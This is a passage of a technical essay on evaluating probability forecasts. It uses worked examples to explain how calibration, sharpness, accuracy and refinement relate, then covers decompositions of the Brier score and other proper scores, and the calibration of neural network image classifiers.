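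Accuracy and calibration together do not determine sharpness. Mixed and Moderate both classify 80 of 100 cases correctly and are perfectly calibrated, but V is 0.12 for Mixed and 0.16 for Moderate. Mixed assigns probabilities of 0 or 1 to 50 cases and probabilities close to 0.5 to the rest, while Moderate's probabilities are equally far from 0.5 in every case.

Finley's tornado forecasts are a real example if we replace each of his two labels with the observed frequency of tornadoes for that label. The resulting probabilities are always below 0.5, and so is a constant forecast of the base rate. Both therefore amount to predicting "no tornado" every time and have the same accuracy, 98.2%. Both are also calibrated, but V is 0.0153 for Finley's forecasts and 0.0179 for the constant forecast.

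Accuracy can also vary while sharpness and calibration stay fixed. A sixth forecaster, Selective, says 1 on 18 cases (all events), 0 on 18 cases (no events) and 0.5 on the remaining 64 (32 events). Selective is calibrated and has the same V as Moderate, 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, but an accuracy of only 0.68.

Calibration alone differs between Moderate and the earlier forecaster who says 0.8 and 0.2 equally often. The event follows 90% of the 0.8 forecasts and 30% of the 0.2 forecasts. We call this forecaster Low because every forecast is 10 percentage points too low. Low has the same V and accuracy as Moderate but a reliability term of 0.01.

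| Forecaster | Accuracy | Reliability term | V | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mixed | 0.80 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Selective | 0.68 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Low | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Moderate, Selective and Low also have the same Brier score, so the Brier score and V together would not distinguish them. (Low faces a slightly different set of cases, in which 60% are events.)

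### The range of V for a calibrated forecaster

The ICLR Blogposts essay *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* describes calibration and discrimination as "two orthogonal axes". This is right for separation, which is what the essay means by discrimination. Sharpness is less independent, because a calibrated forecaster's V depends partly on her accuracy.

Let d be the larger of p and 1 − p, the probability that the forecaster gives to the outcome she thinks more likely. For forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, d is 0.8. If she is calibrated, she is right in 80% of the cases she puts at 0.8, where she predicts yes, and in 80% of those she puts at 0.2, where she predicts no. In general, she is right in a fraction d of the cases at each forecast, so her accuracy, a, is the mean of d over all cases.

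Since p(1 − p) equals d(1 − d), V is the mean of d minus the mean of d². The mean of d² is a² plus the variance of d, which gives

V = a(1 − a) − variance of d.

V is therefore highest when d does not vary, as with Moderate. For Mixed, d is 1 on half the cases and 0.6 on the other half, so its variance is 0.04 and V is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Among calibrated forecasters with the same accuracy, the one whose confidence varies most from case to case is the sharpest.

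There is a limit to this variation because d can never be less than 0.5. It follows that d(1 − d) is at least 0.5(1 − d), and averaging over all the cases gives a lower limit for V of (1 − a)/2. So

(1 − a)/2 ≤ V ≤ a(1 − a).

If a forecaster is calibrated and has an accuracy of 0.8, V must lie between 0.10 and 0.16. For example, she reaches 0.10 over 100 cases by assigning a probability of 1 to 30 cases, 0 to another 30 and 0.5 to the other 40. She is right about all 60 cases where her forecast is certain and 20 of the other 40.

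| Accuracy | Lowest V | Highest V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The range is widest at an accuracy of 0.75 and shrinks to a single value at accuracies of 0.5 and 1. A calibrated forecaster who is right half the time must always forecast 0.5, and one who is always right must always forecast 0 or 1.

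The ranges for different accuracies overlap, so the sharper of two calibrated forecasters can be the less accurate one. If Selective were certain about 20 cases of each kind instead of 18, V would be 0.15 and accuracy 0.70. Selective would then be sharper than Moderate and have a better Brier score, but would be right in 10 fewer cases.

When an event is rare, a calibrated forecaster's accuracy and V can vary even less. A calibrated forecaster is always at least as accurate as someone who always predicts the more common outcome, because the mean of d is at least the larger of b and 1 − b, where b is the base rate. If 5% of patients have a disease, every calibrated doctor has an accuracy of at least 0.95 and a V of at most 0.0475, however little she knows about individual patients.

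The mean of d, which is the mean of max(p, 1 − p), is also one of the alternative measures of sharpness. For a calibrated forecaster it equals accuracy exactly, so it is not independent of accuracy. This is why Moderate and Mixed tie at 0.8. Without calibration the two numbers can differ. Extreme has a mean of 1 and an accuracy of 0.8, and Uninformed has a mean of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.5. The two can also be equal for an uncalibrated forecaster such as Low, for which both are 0.8.

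### Why sharpness is a merit only with calibration

Accuracy limits V only when forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster with Moderate's accuracy of 0.8 could have a V of 0 by forecasting only 1 and 0, or almost 0.25 by forecasting only 0.51 and 0.49. Someone who says 0.75 before every event and 0.25 before every non-event has an accuracy of 1 and a V of 0.1875, whereas a calibrated forecaster with that accuracy would have a V of 0.

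Uninformed and Moderate could both reach a V of 0 by rounding every forecast to 0 or 1, so a low V is evidence of knowledge only if the observed frequencies match the forecasts.

Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* against using calibration alone to identify experts, because a forecaster can always make her calibration score as small as she likes. They recommend the Brier score instead, since it also reflects how well she sorts the cases. They give a simple procedure by which a forecaster can gain calibration without losing that expertise.

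Economic forecasts can differ widely in accuracy even when they appear well calibrated. Pohle found no signs of miscalibration in the average forecasts of US inflation and economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. But the forecasts were much worse for the next quarter than for the current one, which he attributed to a lack of resolution. In the Bank of England's forecasts, resolution fell gradually towards zero as the horizon lengthened, and miscalibration often rose after that.

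### Comparing calibrated forecasters by refinement

V ranks all calibrated forecasters in a single order, but the order depends on the choice of squared error. DeGroot and Fienberg's refinement ordering avoids that choice. It counts one calibrated forecaster as at least as refined as another if someone could produce the second's pattern of forecasts from the first's by discarding information.

To make this precise, let A(x) be the share of cases on which forecaster A says x, and B(y) the share on which forecaster B says y. Let h(y | x) be the probability of replacing A's forecast x with y. A is at least as refined as B if there is a choice of h for which, at every y,

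sum over x of h(y | x)A(x) = B(y), and

sum over x of h(y | x)xA(x) = yB(y).

The first equation ensures that each new forecast value occurs as often as it does in B, and the second ensures that the new forecasts are calibrated. The merger that turns Mixed into Moderate satisfies both. Mixed assigns 1 to a quarter of the cases and 0.6 to another quarter. The merger replaces both values with 0.8, which then appears on half the cases, as it does in Moderate. The second equation holds because 1 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 = 0.8 × 0.5.

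Turning Mixed into Selective also requires randomization. The procedure keeps a random 72% of Mixed's forecasts of 1 and a random 72% of its forecasts of 0, and replaces all its other forecasts with 0.5. This leaves 18 cases at 1 and 18 at 0. The other 64 contain 7 + 15 + 10 = 32 events, so 0.5 matches their event frequency. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) compares this to passing the forecasts through a noisy channel. The procedure reproduces how often Selective uses each forecast and how often the event follows, although it may not assign each forecast to the same cases.

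Going from Moderate to Mixed would split the cases at 0.8 into some at 1 and some at 0.6. The average forecast would stay the same. Economists call such a change a mean-preserving spread.

DeGroot and Fienberg also give a test that does not require finding h. A forecast's shortfall at a level t is the amount by which it falls below t, or zero if it is at or above t. A is at least as refined as B if A's average shortfall is at least as large as B's at every level.

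| Level t | Moderate | Selective | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.172 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.336 | 0.35 |

Mixed has the largest average shortfall in every row, sometimes tied with Moderate, so it is more refined than both Moderate and Selective. Selective has a larger average shortfall than Moderate at 0.2 and 0.8 but a smaller one in between, so neither is more refined than the other.

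A more refined forecaster cannot have a higher V or a lower accuracy. This follows from another of the equivalent conditions, which says that the more refined forecaster's average of any convex function of the forecasts (one whose graph never bends downwards) is at least as high as the other's. Both max(p, 1 − p) and −p(1 − p) are convex. If one calibrated forecaster is sharper but another is more accurate, neither is more refined than the other.

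The refinement ordering often cannot rank two forecasters. DeGroot describes a version of the test that uses the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income. For forecasts, the curve shows the share of the sum of all stated probabilities that comes from the lowest 10% of forecasts, the lowest 20% and so on. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if her curve never rises above the other's. Delong and Wüthrich say that two curves nearly always cross in practice. The ordering is therefore less useful for choosing between real forecasters than for explaining what it means for one forecaster to know more than another.

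Without calibration, the forecaster with more information may not have the better score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* points out that one forecaster's poor reliability may outweigh another's lack of resolution.

Refinement also assesses each forecaster separately, but a forecaster who ranks low alone may be valuable when combined with another. DeGroot imagines two calibrated experts who always say either 0.25 or 0.75. In 16 typical cases, both say 0.75 nine times, both say 0.25 once, and they disagree six times. The event occurs whenever they agree and never when they disagree. Each expert alone has a V of 0.1875, which is not very sharp, but someone who hears both knows the outcome for certain.

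Averaging the two experts' forecasts would waste most of this information. The average is 0.75, 0.25 or 0.5, and these values separate events from non-events perfectly but are badly miscalibrated. The event always occurs after an average of 0.25 and never after 0.5. The Brier score of the averages is 0.164, only slightly better than 0.1875, although perfect recalibration would reduce it to 0.

### A decision with costs

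The practical value of these properties depends on what someone does with the forecasts. ICLR Blogposts uses a bank that decides whom to lend to from predicted probabilities of default. Suppose that the bank earns $100 on every loan that a borrower repays and loses $300 on every default. Its expected profit from a loan with a default probability of p is

100(1 − p) − 300p = 100 − 400p,

which is positive when p is below 0.25. Let the 100 cases be applicants, half of whom would default, and let the bank lend whenever the forecast is below 0.25.

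| Forecaster | Loans | Profit the bank expects | Actual profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Moderate | 50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Extreme | 50 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Uninformed | 50 | $1,000 | −$5,000 |
| Selective | 18 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Mixed | 25 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

With each calibrated forecaster, the bank correctly predicts its profit before anyone repays or defaults. The reason is that a share p of the applicants with forecast p will default, so the average loss is

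mean of [p × (loss if the event occurs) + (1 − p) × (loss if it does not)],

and this can be calculated from the forecasts alone. The formula works for any loss that depends only on the forecast, the outcome and the resulting decision. If the loss is the squared error, the formula gives V. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, it gives one minus the mean of max(p, 1 − p).

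With Extreme's forecasts, the bank expects five times the profit it makes. With Uninformed's, it expects a profit but makes a large loss. Uninformed and Moderate use the same forecasts equally often, so the bank expects the same profit with either and would discover the difference only when the defaults began.

Calibrated forecasts do not guarantee that the bank makes good lending decisions. Constant is perfectly calibrated, but the bank cannot use its forecasts to identify the 50 applicants who would repay. The bank makes no profit, as it expected. With Moderate's forecasts, the bank lends to 10 people who will default, and only forecasts that better separate the applicants would prevent this.

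If the forecasts are calibrated and the bank knows its costs, it takes the action that is more profitable on average for each group of applicants with the same forecast. Over all applicants, it therefore does at least as well as it would by treating everyone alike. Uninformed's forecasts lack this guarantee, and the bank would have been $5,000 better off refusing everybody than using them. ICLR Blogposts therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that good calibration does not "in any way" guarantee good decisions on individual cases.

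Calibration errors can also change the bank's choices. If each default cost $500 instead of $300, the bank should lend only when p is below one sixth. Moderate's lowest forecast is 0.2, so the bank would lend to nobody and break even. With Extreme's forecasts, it would still lend to 50 people, expecting to make $5,000, but would actually lose $1,000.

A bank with records of past loans could avoid this mistake, because it would see that a fifth of the applicants whom Extreme calls safe go on to default, and it would stop lending to them. With enough records, anyone can set the cut-off from actual profits, and the essay shows that any score that ranks the cases correctly will then serve as well as the true probabilities. The bank could not profit from Uninformed's forecasts however many records it had, because both groups of applicants default equally often.

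The essay gives a similar example with an image classifier that labels half of its images correctly. A second model estimates the probability that each label is right, so that people can check the doubtful ones. It assigns 0.9 to half of the images, of which the classifier gets 80% right, and 0.7 to the other half, of which it gets 20% right. Someone who sends every image below 0.8 to a person will have 80% accuracy on the rest. But someone who wants 80% accuracy and trusts the probabilities will keep all the images, because 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.8, and will get only 50%. A calibrated model that assigned 0.8 and 0.2 would sort the images equally well. Its V would be 0.16, compared with 0.15 for the overconfident model, so choosing by sharpness would favour the overconfident model, which is the worse one.

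The bank's costs also affect which calibrated forecaster it should prefer. The table shows the bank's actual profit when it adjusts its cut-off to the cost of a default.

| Loss on each default | Moderate | Selective | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $3,000 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| $200 | $2,000 | $1,800 | $2,500 |
| $300 | $1,000 | $1,800 | $2,500 |
| $500 | $0 | $1,800 | $2,500 |

When a default costs as much as a good loan earns, both kinds of mistake are equally bad and only accuracy matters, so Moderate and Mixed tie. As defaults become more expensive, knowing that some applicants are certain to repay becomes more valuable. The bank does better with Selective than with Moderate once a default costs more than $220, even though the two have the same V and Brier score.

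Mixed is at least as good as Moderate and Selective in every row. DeGroot states the general result that anyone who can learn only one of two calibrated forecasts should choose the more refined forecaster's, whatever the decision and its costs. The user could always degrade the more refined forecasts into a set with the same properties as the other forecaster's, so they are always at least as useful. For pairs that refinement does not rank, such as Moderate and Selective, the choice depends on the costs.

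## Estimating the terms and extending them to other scores, 2008 to 2026

If a statistical model never gives the same forecast twice, Murphy's formula assigns it perfect resolution, even if its forecasts are random. Analysts therefore need another way to estimate how often the event follows a forecast of 0.37 when the model has given that forecast only once.

Estimates of the terms depend heavily on the method. For example, a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for four cases, and the event occurs in the second and fourth. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.87/4 = 0.2175. The base rate is 0.5, so the uncertainty term is 0.25. If each forecast forms its own group, resolution is 0.25, the highest possible value, and the reliability term equals the Brier score.

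### What bins leave out

Most analysts sort the forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. Murphy's three terms may then not add up to the Brier score. Suppose one bin holds forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2, and the other holds 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.75. If the event occurs only for the higher forecast in each bin, the observed frequency is 0.5 in both. Reliability is the mean of 0.3² and 0.25², or 0.07625, resolution is zero, and uncertainty is 0.25. The three terms add up to 0.32625, which is 50% more than the actual Brier score of 0.2175.

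Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, found what was missing. Murphy's derivation assumes that all the forecasts in a group are equal. When they differ, the mean squared error in a bin also depends on how much the forecasts vary and on whether the higher ones went to the events. Yates's covariance formula, applied inside each bin, contains both effects. Averaging over the bins gives

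Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − 2 × within-bin covariance.

In the example, the within-bin variance averages 0.01625 and the covariance 0.0625, so the total is 0.32625 + 0.01625 − 0.125 = 0.2175, which equals the Brier score. The covariance is positive because in each bin the forecaster gave a higher probability to the case in which the event occurred (0.3 rather than 0.1, and 0.9 rather than 0.6), which the bin averages don't show.

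Stephenson and colleagues tested the formula on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. With a single bin, the three traditional terms reduced to the uncertainty term, 0.25, as if the forecasts contained no information. The two extra terms remained substantial with five bins or fewer.

The placement of the extra terms is a matter of choice. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution because a forecaster cannot easily remove them by recalibration. This "generalized resolution" is 0.109 in the example. The difference between it and ordinary resolution is the resolution lost by publishing only the bin averages, which matters in practice because some weather centres publish probabilities in broad categories.

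Siegert prefers to calculate reliability by subtracting the score of the recalibrated forecasts from the score of the original ones, which puts the extra terms into reliability. Replacing the four forecasts with their bin frequencies makes each forecast 0.5 and gives a score of 0.25, so the reliability term is 0.2175 − 0.25 = −0.0325. The negative value means that this recalibration would make the score worse. In such cases, Siegert leaves the forecasts unchanged and sets the reliability term to zero.

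### Luck in small groups

Larger bins hide more detail, but smaller ones are more affected by chance. Suppose Moderate's probabilities are exactly right, so each case forecast at 0.8 has an 80% chance of the event. Among 50 such cases, the event will seldom occur exactly 40 times. The observed frequency has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, and the same holds for the group at 0.2. The reliability term squares the gap between forecast and frequency, so over many repetitions it would average 0.0032 instead of zero. With only five cases in each group, it would average 0.032.

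The estimate of resolution usually rises too, because chance also scatters the observed frequencies around the base rate. The two errors largely cancel in the Brier score, so the score does not show them. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard method overestimates the reliability term and underestimates the uncertainty term, while resolution can err either way. Resolution can be underestimated because the base rate is calculated from the same cases and so lies slightly too close to the observed frequencies. This is the only effect left for a forecaster whose groups contain only events or only non-events, so the estimate of resolution is slightly too low.

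Ferro and Fricker proved that no unbiased decomposition exists, but they offered one with smaller biases. For a group of n_k cases with an observed frequency of o_k, their correction is

o_k(1 − o_k)/(n_k − 1).

The method calculates a correction for each group, averages the corrections weighted by group size, and subtracts the average from both reliability and resolution. It also adds b(1 − b)/(N − 1) to resolution and to the uncertainty term, where b is the base rate and N the number of cases. The corrected terms still combine to give the same Brier score. Groups of one case get no correction, so the method leaves reliability unchanged for a model that never repeats a forecast.

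In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert (2013) tried the correction on an artificial forecaster with a true reliability term of 0.034 and a true resolution of 0.029. In 100 trials of 250 forecasts each, the standard method overestimated both by about 0.003 on average. The corrected estimates were too low by about 0.001 for reliability and 0.0003 for resolution.

He also scored ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal norm. The correction lowered resolution only slightly, from 0.0542 to 0.0537, but it cut the reliability term by more than half, from 0.0009 to 0.0004. Sampling error therefore distorts the assessment of well-calibrated models the most. The correction can also overshoot. Moderate's reliability term is exactly zero on the 100 cases, so subtracting 0.0033 makes it negative.

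Jochen Bröcker warned in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2012) that, because of the same problem, the sample terms give too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. The estimate is based on recalibrating the forecasts to the frequencies observed in the sample, which partly reflect chance and will differ in new cases.

### The same split for any proper score

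Any proper score can be decomposed this way, although Murphy derived his terms from the algebra of squares. DeGroot and Fienberg had shown this for yes-or-no events, and Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes in his 2009 journal article, *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*.

For a yes-or-no event, let s(p, q) be the average score of a forecast p when the event occurs with frequency q. Under a proper score this is lowest when p = q. Call that lowest value e(q), the entropy, and call the excess d(p, q) = s(p, q) − e(q) the divergence, which is never negative. The average score in a group with forecast f_k and observed frequency o_k is then

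d(f_k, o_k) + e(o_k).

Someone who always forecasts the base rate b scores d(b, o_k) + e(o_k) in the same group, and e(b) over all the cases. The mean of e(o_k) must therefore be e(b) minus the mean of d(b, o_k). Substituting this gives

mean score = mean of d(f_k, o_k) − mean of d(b, o_k) + e(b).

These are again reliability, resolution and uncertainty. With the Brier score, the divergence is (p − q)² and the entropy is q(1 − q), which gives back Murphy's formula. Log loss is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its entropy is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), and its divergence is

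q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

With logarithms to base 2, the five imaginary forecasters have the following terms in bits.

| Forecaster | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Extreme | infinite | 0.28 | 1 | infinite |
| Uninformed | 0.32 | 0 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.49 |

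Extreme's infinite log loss comes entirely from the reliability term. Extreme sorts cases exactly as well as Moderate does, and recalibration would reduce its loss to 0.72 bits. The Korean solar-flare service's infinite log loss must also come from miscalibration, since recalibrating its past forecasts would have given a finite score.

The resolution of a given sorting of cases also depends on the score used. Selective, the calibrated forecaster who is certain about 36 cases and gives 0.5 for the rest, and Moderate both have a Brier resolution of 0.09. Under log loss, Selective's resolution is 0.36 bits and Moderate's is 0.28, because the credit for certainty is greater under entropy.

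Siegert's method of subtracting average scores extends to other scores with almost no algebra. For any score, the three terms add up to the average score of the original forecasts, because the average score of the recalibrated forecasts cancels out.

This derivation makes explicit two choices that Murphy's formula leaves implicit: how to recalibrate the forecasts and which simple forecast to use as the reference. Siegert decomposed a score, measured in degrees, for forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe from 1983 to 2009. With the long-run distribution of temperatures as the reference, resolution was 0.079 degrees. However, temperatures had a clear trend, and predicting each summer partly from the previous one gave a better reference. Resolution fell to 0.043 degrees with that reference, so almost half of the original figure had come from comparing the forecasts with a weaker one.

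### A fit that chooses its own bins

Recalibrating with bins also requires choosing how many to use. In 2021 Dimitriadis and colleagues examined forecasts of rain at Niamey, in Niger, for 86 days in the summer of 2016. For one forecasting method, graphs of forecasts against observed frequencies looked very different with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. An analyst could choose the number that made the forecasts look best, perhaps without meaning to.

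Their method, CORP, removes the choice by assuming that the event does not become less frequent as the forecast rises. Among all recalibrations that respect this order, CORP uses the one with the lowest Brier score on the data, which it finds with a procedure called pool-adjacent-violators. The analyst lists the outcomes in order of the forecasts and, wherever a value is higher than the next one, replaces both with their average. This continues, with whole blocks of cases averaged where necessary, until no value is higher than the next.

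For the forecasts 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The second outcome exceeds the third, so the procedure averages them, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These values never decrease, so they are the fit. The fit has three bins, with boundaries determined by the data.

The fitted values have squared errors of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and so a Brier score of 0.125. Subtracting scores as Siegert does gives

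miscalibration = 0.2175 − 0.125 = 0.0925

discrimination = 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125

and the decomposition is 0.0925 − 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.2175. "Discrimination" here means separation. Neither term can be negative, and they always add up exactly. The same fit is also the best ordered recalibration for every other proper score. When the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts, as they do for Moderate and Mixed, the terms equal Murphy's.

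The order assumption also answers an old complaint about Murphy's resolution, which is perfect for a forecaster who says 0 before every event and 1 before every non-event. CORP pools all of that forecaster's cases into one bin at the base rate, so discrimination is zero and miscalibration is 0.75. Like the AUC, CORP gives no credit for reversed labels.

At Niamey the decomposition changed the picture of the leading European weather model.

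| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| The same, after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistical model using past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The uncertainty term was 0.244, so the ensemble (52 runs of the model) did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. But it separated wet days from dry ones better than climatology did, and its poor score came from miscalibration. Statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination. With only 86 days, differences of 0.01 in discrimination may well be due to chance.

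Luck matters even more with four cases. Suppose the forecasts 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 were worthless, so that two events and two non-events were equally likely to fall in any of their six possible orders. CORP's discrimination would be 0.25, 0.125, 0.083, 0.083, 0 and 0 in the six orders, an average of 0.09. Worthless forecasts would therefore have, on average, the same discrimination as Moderate's. This happens because the fit can turn lucky runs into bins of pure events or non-events, while the order assumption keeps discrimination from falling below zero, so any error in estimating a true value of zero is upward.

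The average for worthless forecasts falls to about 0.011 with 100 cases and 0.002 with 1,000, if half of the cases are events and all the forecasts differ. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend CORP's discrimination as an alternative to the AUC, but luck does not inflate the AUC's average, which is exactly 0.5 over the six orders. Any single AUC value from four cases still means little.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, regard CORP's kind of fit as prone to overfitting. They recalibrate with a straight line, which is less flexible but more stable, and provide the first tests of whether two forecasters differ significantly in miscalibration or in discrimination. For example, when professional forecasters and ordinary consumers predict US inflation, their average scores usually do not differ significantly and their calibration is similar, but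 the professionals discriminate significantly better. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, uses a version of CORP for more than two classes and leaves its possible biases to later work.

The methods divide the same score of 0.2175 very differently.

| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One group per forecast | 0.2175 | 0.2500 |
| Two bins, extra terms in resolution | 0.0763 | 0.1088 |
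| Two bins, extra terms in reliability | −0.0325 | 0 |
| Non-decreasing fit (CORP) | 0.0925 | 0.1250 |
| Straight line | 0.0100 | 0.0425 |

None of these estimates is reliable with four cases. Even with the straight line, the estimated discrimination of worthless forecasts would average 0.083. The line's advantage over CORP appears in larger samples. With 100 cases, its average is 0.0025, about a quarter of CORP's.

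### What equal forecasts can hide

Unlimited data would remove the sampling errors but would not show whether a forecaster had given the same forecast to cases with different probabilities. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the resulting loss "grouping loss". They compare each forecast with the true probability of the event given everything the model can observe about the case.

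Their example has eight cases. A model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first four and 0.3 to the other four. The event occurs in three of the first group and two of the second, so the observed frequencies are 0.75 and 0.5. But the features available to the model distinguish two kinds of case within the first group, two cases with a true probability of 1 and two with a true probability of 0.5. Every case in the second group has a true probability of 0.5.

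On the scale where the Brier score runs from 0 to 1, the model scores 0.25. Miscalibration accounts for the mean of 0.15² and 0.2², or 0.031. In the first group the true probabilities lie 0.25 either side of 0.75, which adds 0.0625 for half of the cases, again 0.031 overall. This is the grouping loss. The remaining 0.1875 is irreducible loss, the score of a model that states every true probability correctly. In general,

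Brier score = reliability + grouping loss + irreducible loss,

and the last two make up the refinement term.

Kull and Flach also separate out the part of miscalibration that comes from a wrong average. The model's mean forecast is 0.6 and the base rate is 0.625, so adding 0.025 to every forecast would lower the Brier score by only 0.025², or about 0.0006. The adjustment requires knowing the base rate but not the individual outcomes.

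A calibration check cannot detect grouping loss because it uses only forecasts and outcomes. If the model's forecast for the first group were 0.75, the long-run event frequency would be 75% whether all four cases had a true probability of 0.75 or two had 1 and two had 0.5, so more data would not reveal the difference. The Brier score and resolution would also be the same in both situations. They reflect the mix of outcomes in the group, but not whether a better model could have divided it.

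A calibrated classifier can still be wrong about individuals, with serious consequences. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, but only 20% of another do. If the subgroups are equally large, the grouping loss is 0.16, twice the irreducible loss of 0.08. In an example from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, although the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Grouping loss accounts for 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25.

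Finding such subgroups requires information about the cases beyond their forecasts. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the cases that share a forecast into regions according to their features and compare the observed frequencies between regions. The differences give a lower bound on the grouping loss, because cases within a region may still have different true probabilities. Binning the forecasts would inflate this estimate by mixing cases with different forecasts, so they estimate that effect and subtract it.

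The boundary between grouping loss and irreducible loss depends on the features available to the model. A new blood test, for example, might distinguish between patients who had looked identical. Some of the previously irreducible loss would then become grouping loss for any model that did not use the test.

### Reading a single Brier score

The size of the irreducible loss explains several common mistakes about the Brier score. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) corrects these mistakes for medical researchers. Hoessly simulates patients with known risks so that he can score a "perfect" model, one that predicts each patient's true risk.

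Even a perfect model has a median Brier score of 0.167 if true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score of zero requires every forecast to be either 0 or 1 and correct, and in medicine this more likely indicates an error or overfitting than a perfect model.

A lower Brier score does not identify the better model when the models are tested on different patients. Hoessly based two simulations on a US health survey in which 26.3% of people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. A perfect model of smoking scored 0.168, while a model of osteoporosis that overstated every risk by 10 percentage points scored 0.064. The problem remains when the base rates are equal. With a base rate of 50% in both data sets, a perfect model scored 0.200 on patients whose risks clustered around the middle, while a model with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179 on patients whose risks were more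 spread out. Subtracting the uncertainty term would not have helped, since it was the same for both.

The osteoporosis model also shows that a low Brier score does not imply good calibration. Its average forecast was about 17% for a disease that affects 7%, yet its score was only 0.01 worse than the perfect model's 0.054. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the score however rare the disease is.

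Even the perfect osteoporosis model scored only 0.011 better than b(1 − b), the score from always forecasting the base rate. Many readers also take b(1 − b) as the score of a useless model. Hoessly is right that a score near it does not prove that the model's risks are wrong. But such a score does show that the model separates these patients only a little better than the base rate would, and a doctor may reasonably care about that.

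In small samples, even a perfect model can score worse than always predicting the base rate. This happened in 6% of Hoessly's simulations with 300 patients whose true risks lay between 0 and 0.2.

Comparisons on the same patients are much safer, but they still depend on how the score weights errors. If the true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.1125 expected for a forecast of 25%. A patient might well prefer the exaggerated warning to being told there is no risk. Log loss reverses the order, because the forecast of 0 has an infinite expected penalty.

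## Image classifiers that gained calibration and lost discrimination, 2017 to 2026

Calibration became a standard concern in machine learning after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that accurate image classifiers were badly overconfident. The paper compared two neural networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. For each photograph, a network gives 100 probabilities that add up to 1. It predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A five-layer network of a 1990s design misclassified 45% of the test images, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network misclassified 28%, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

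The likely cause is training, which lowers the log loss on a set of labelled images. Once a large network classifies nearly all of those images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the log loss on new images got worse while the share of errors fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate but less calibrated. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, but did not claim to have proved the cause.

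### Expected calibration error

To measure the problem they used expected calibration error, which other researchers had proposed in 2015. The analyst sorts the images into bins by confidence, usually 15 bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Expected calibration error resembles the reliability term but uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. Extreme, who is always certain and right 80% of the time, has an expected calibration error of 0.20 and a reliability term of 0.04.

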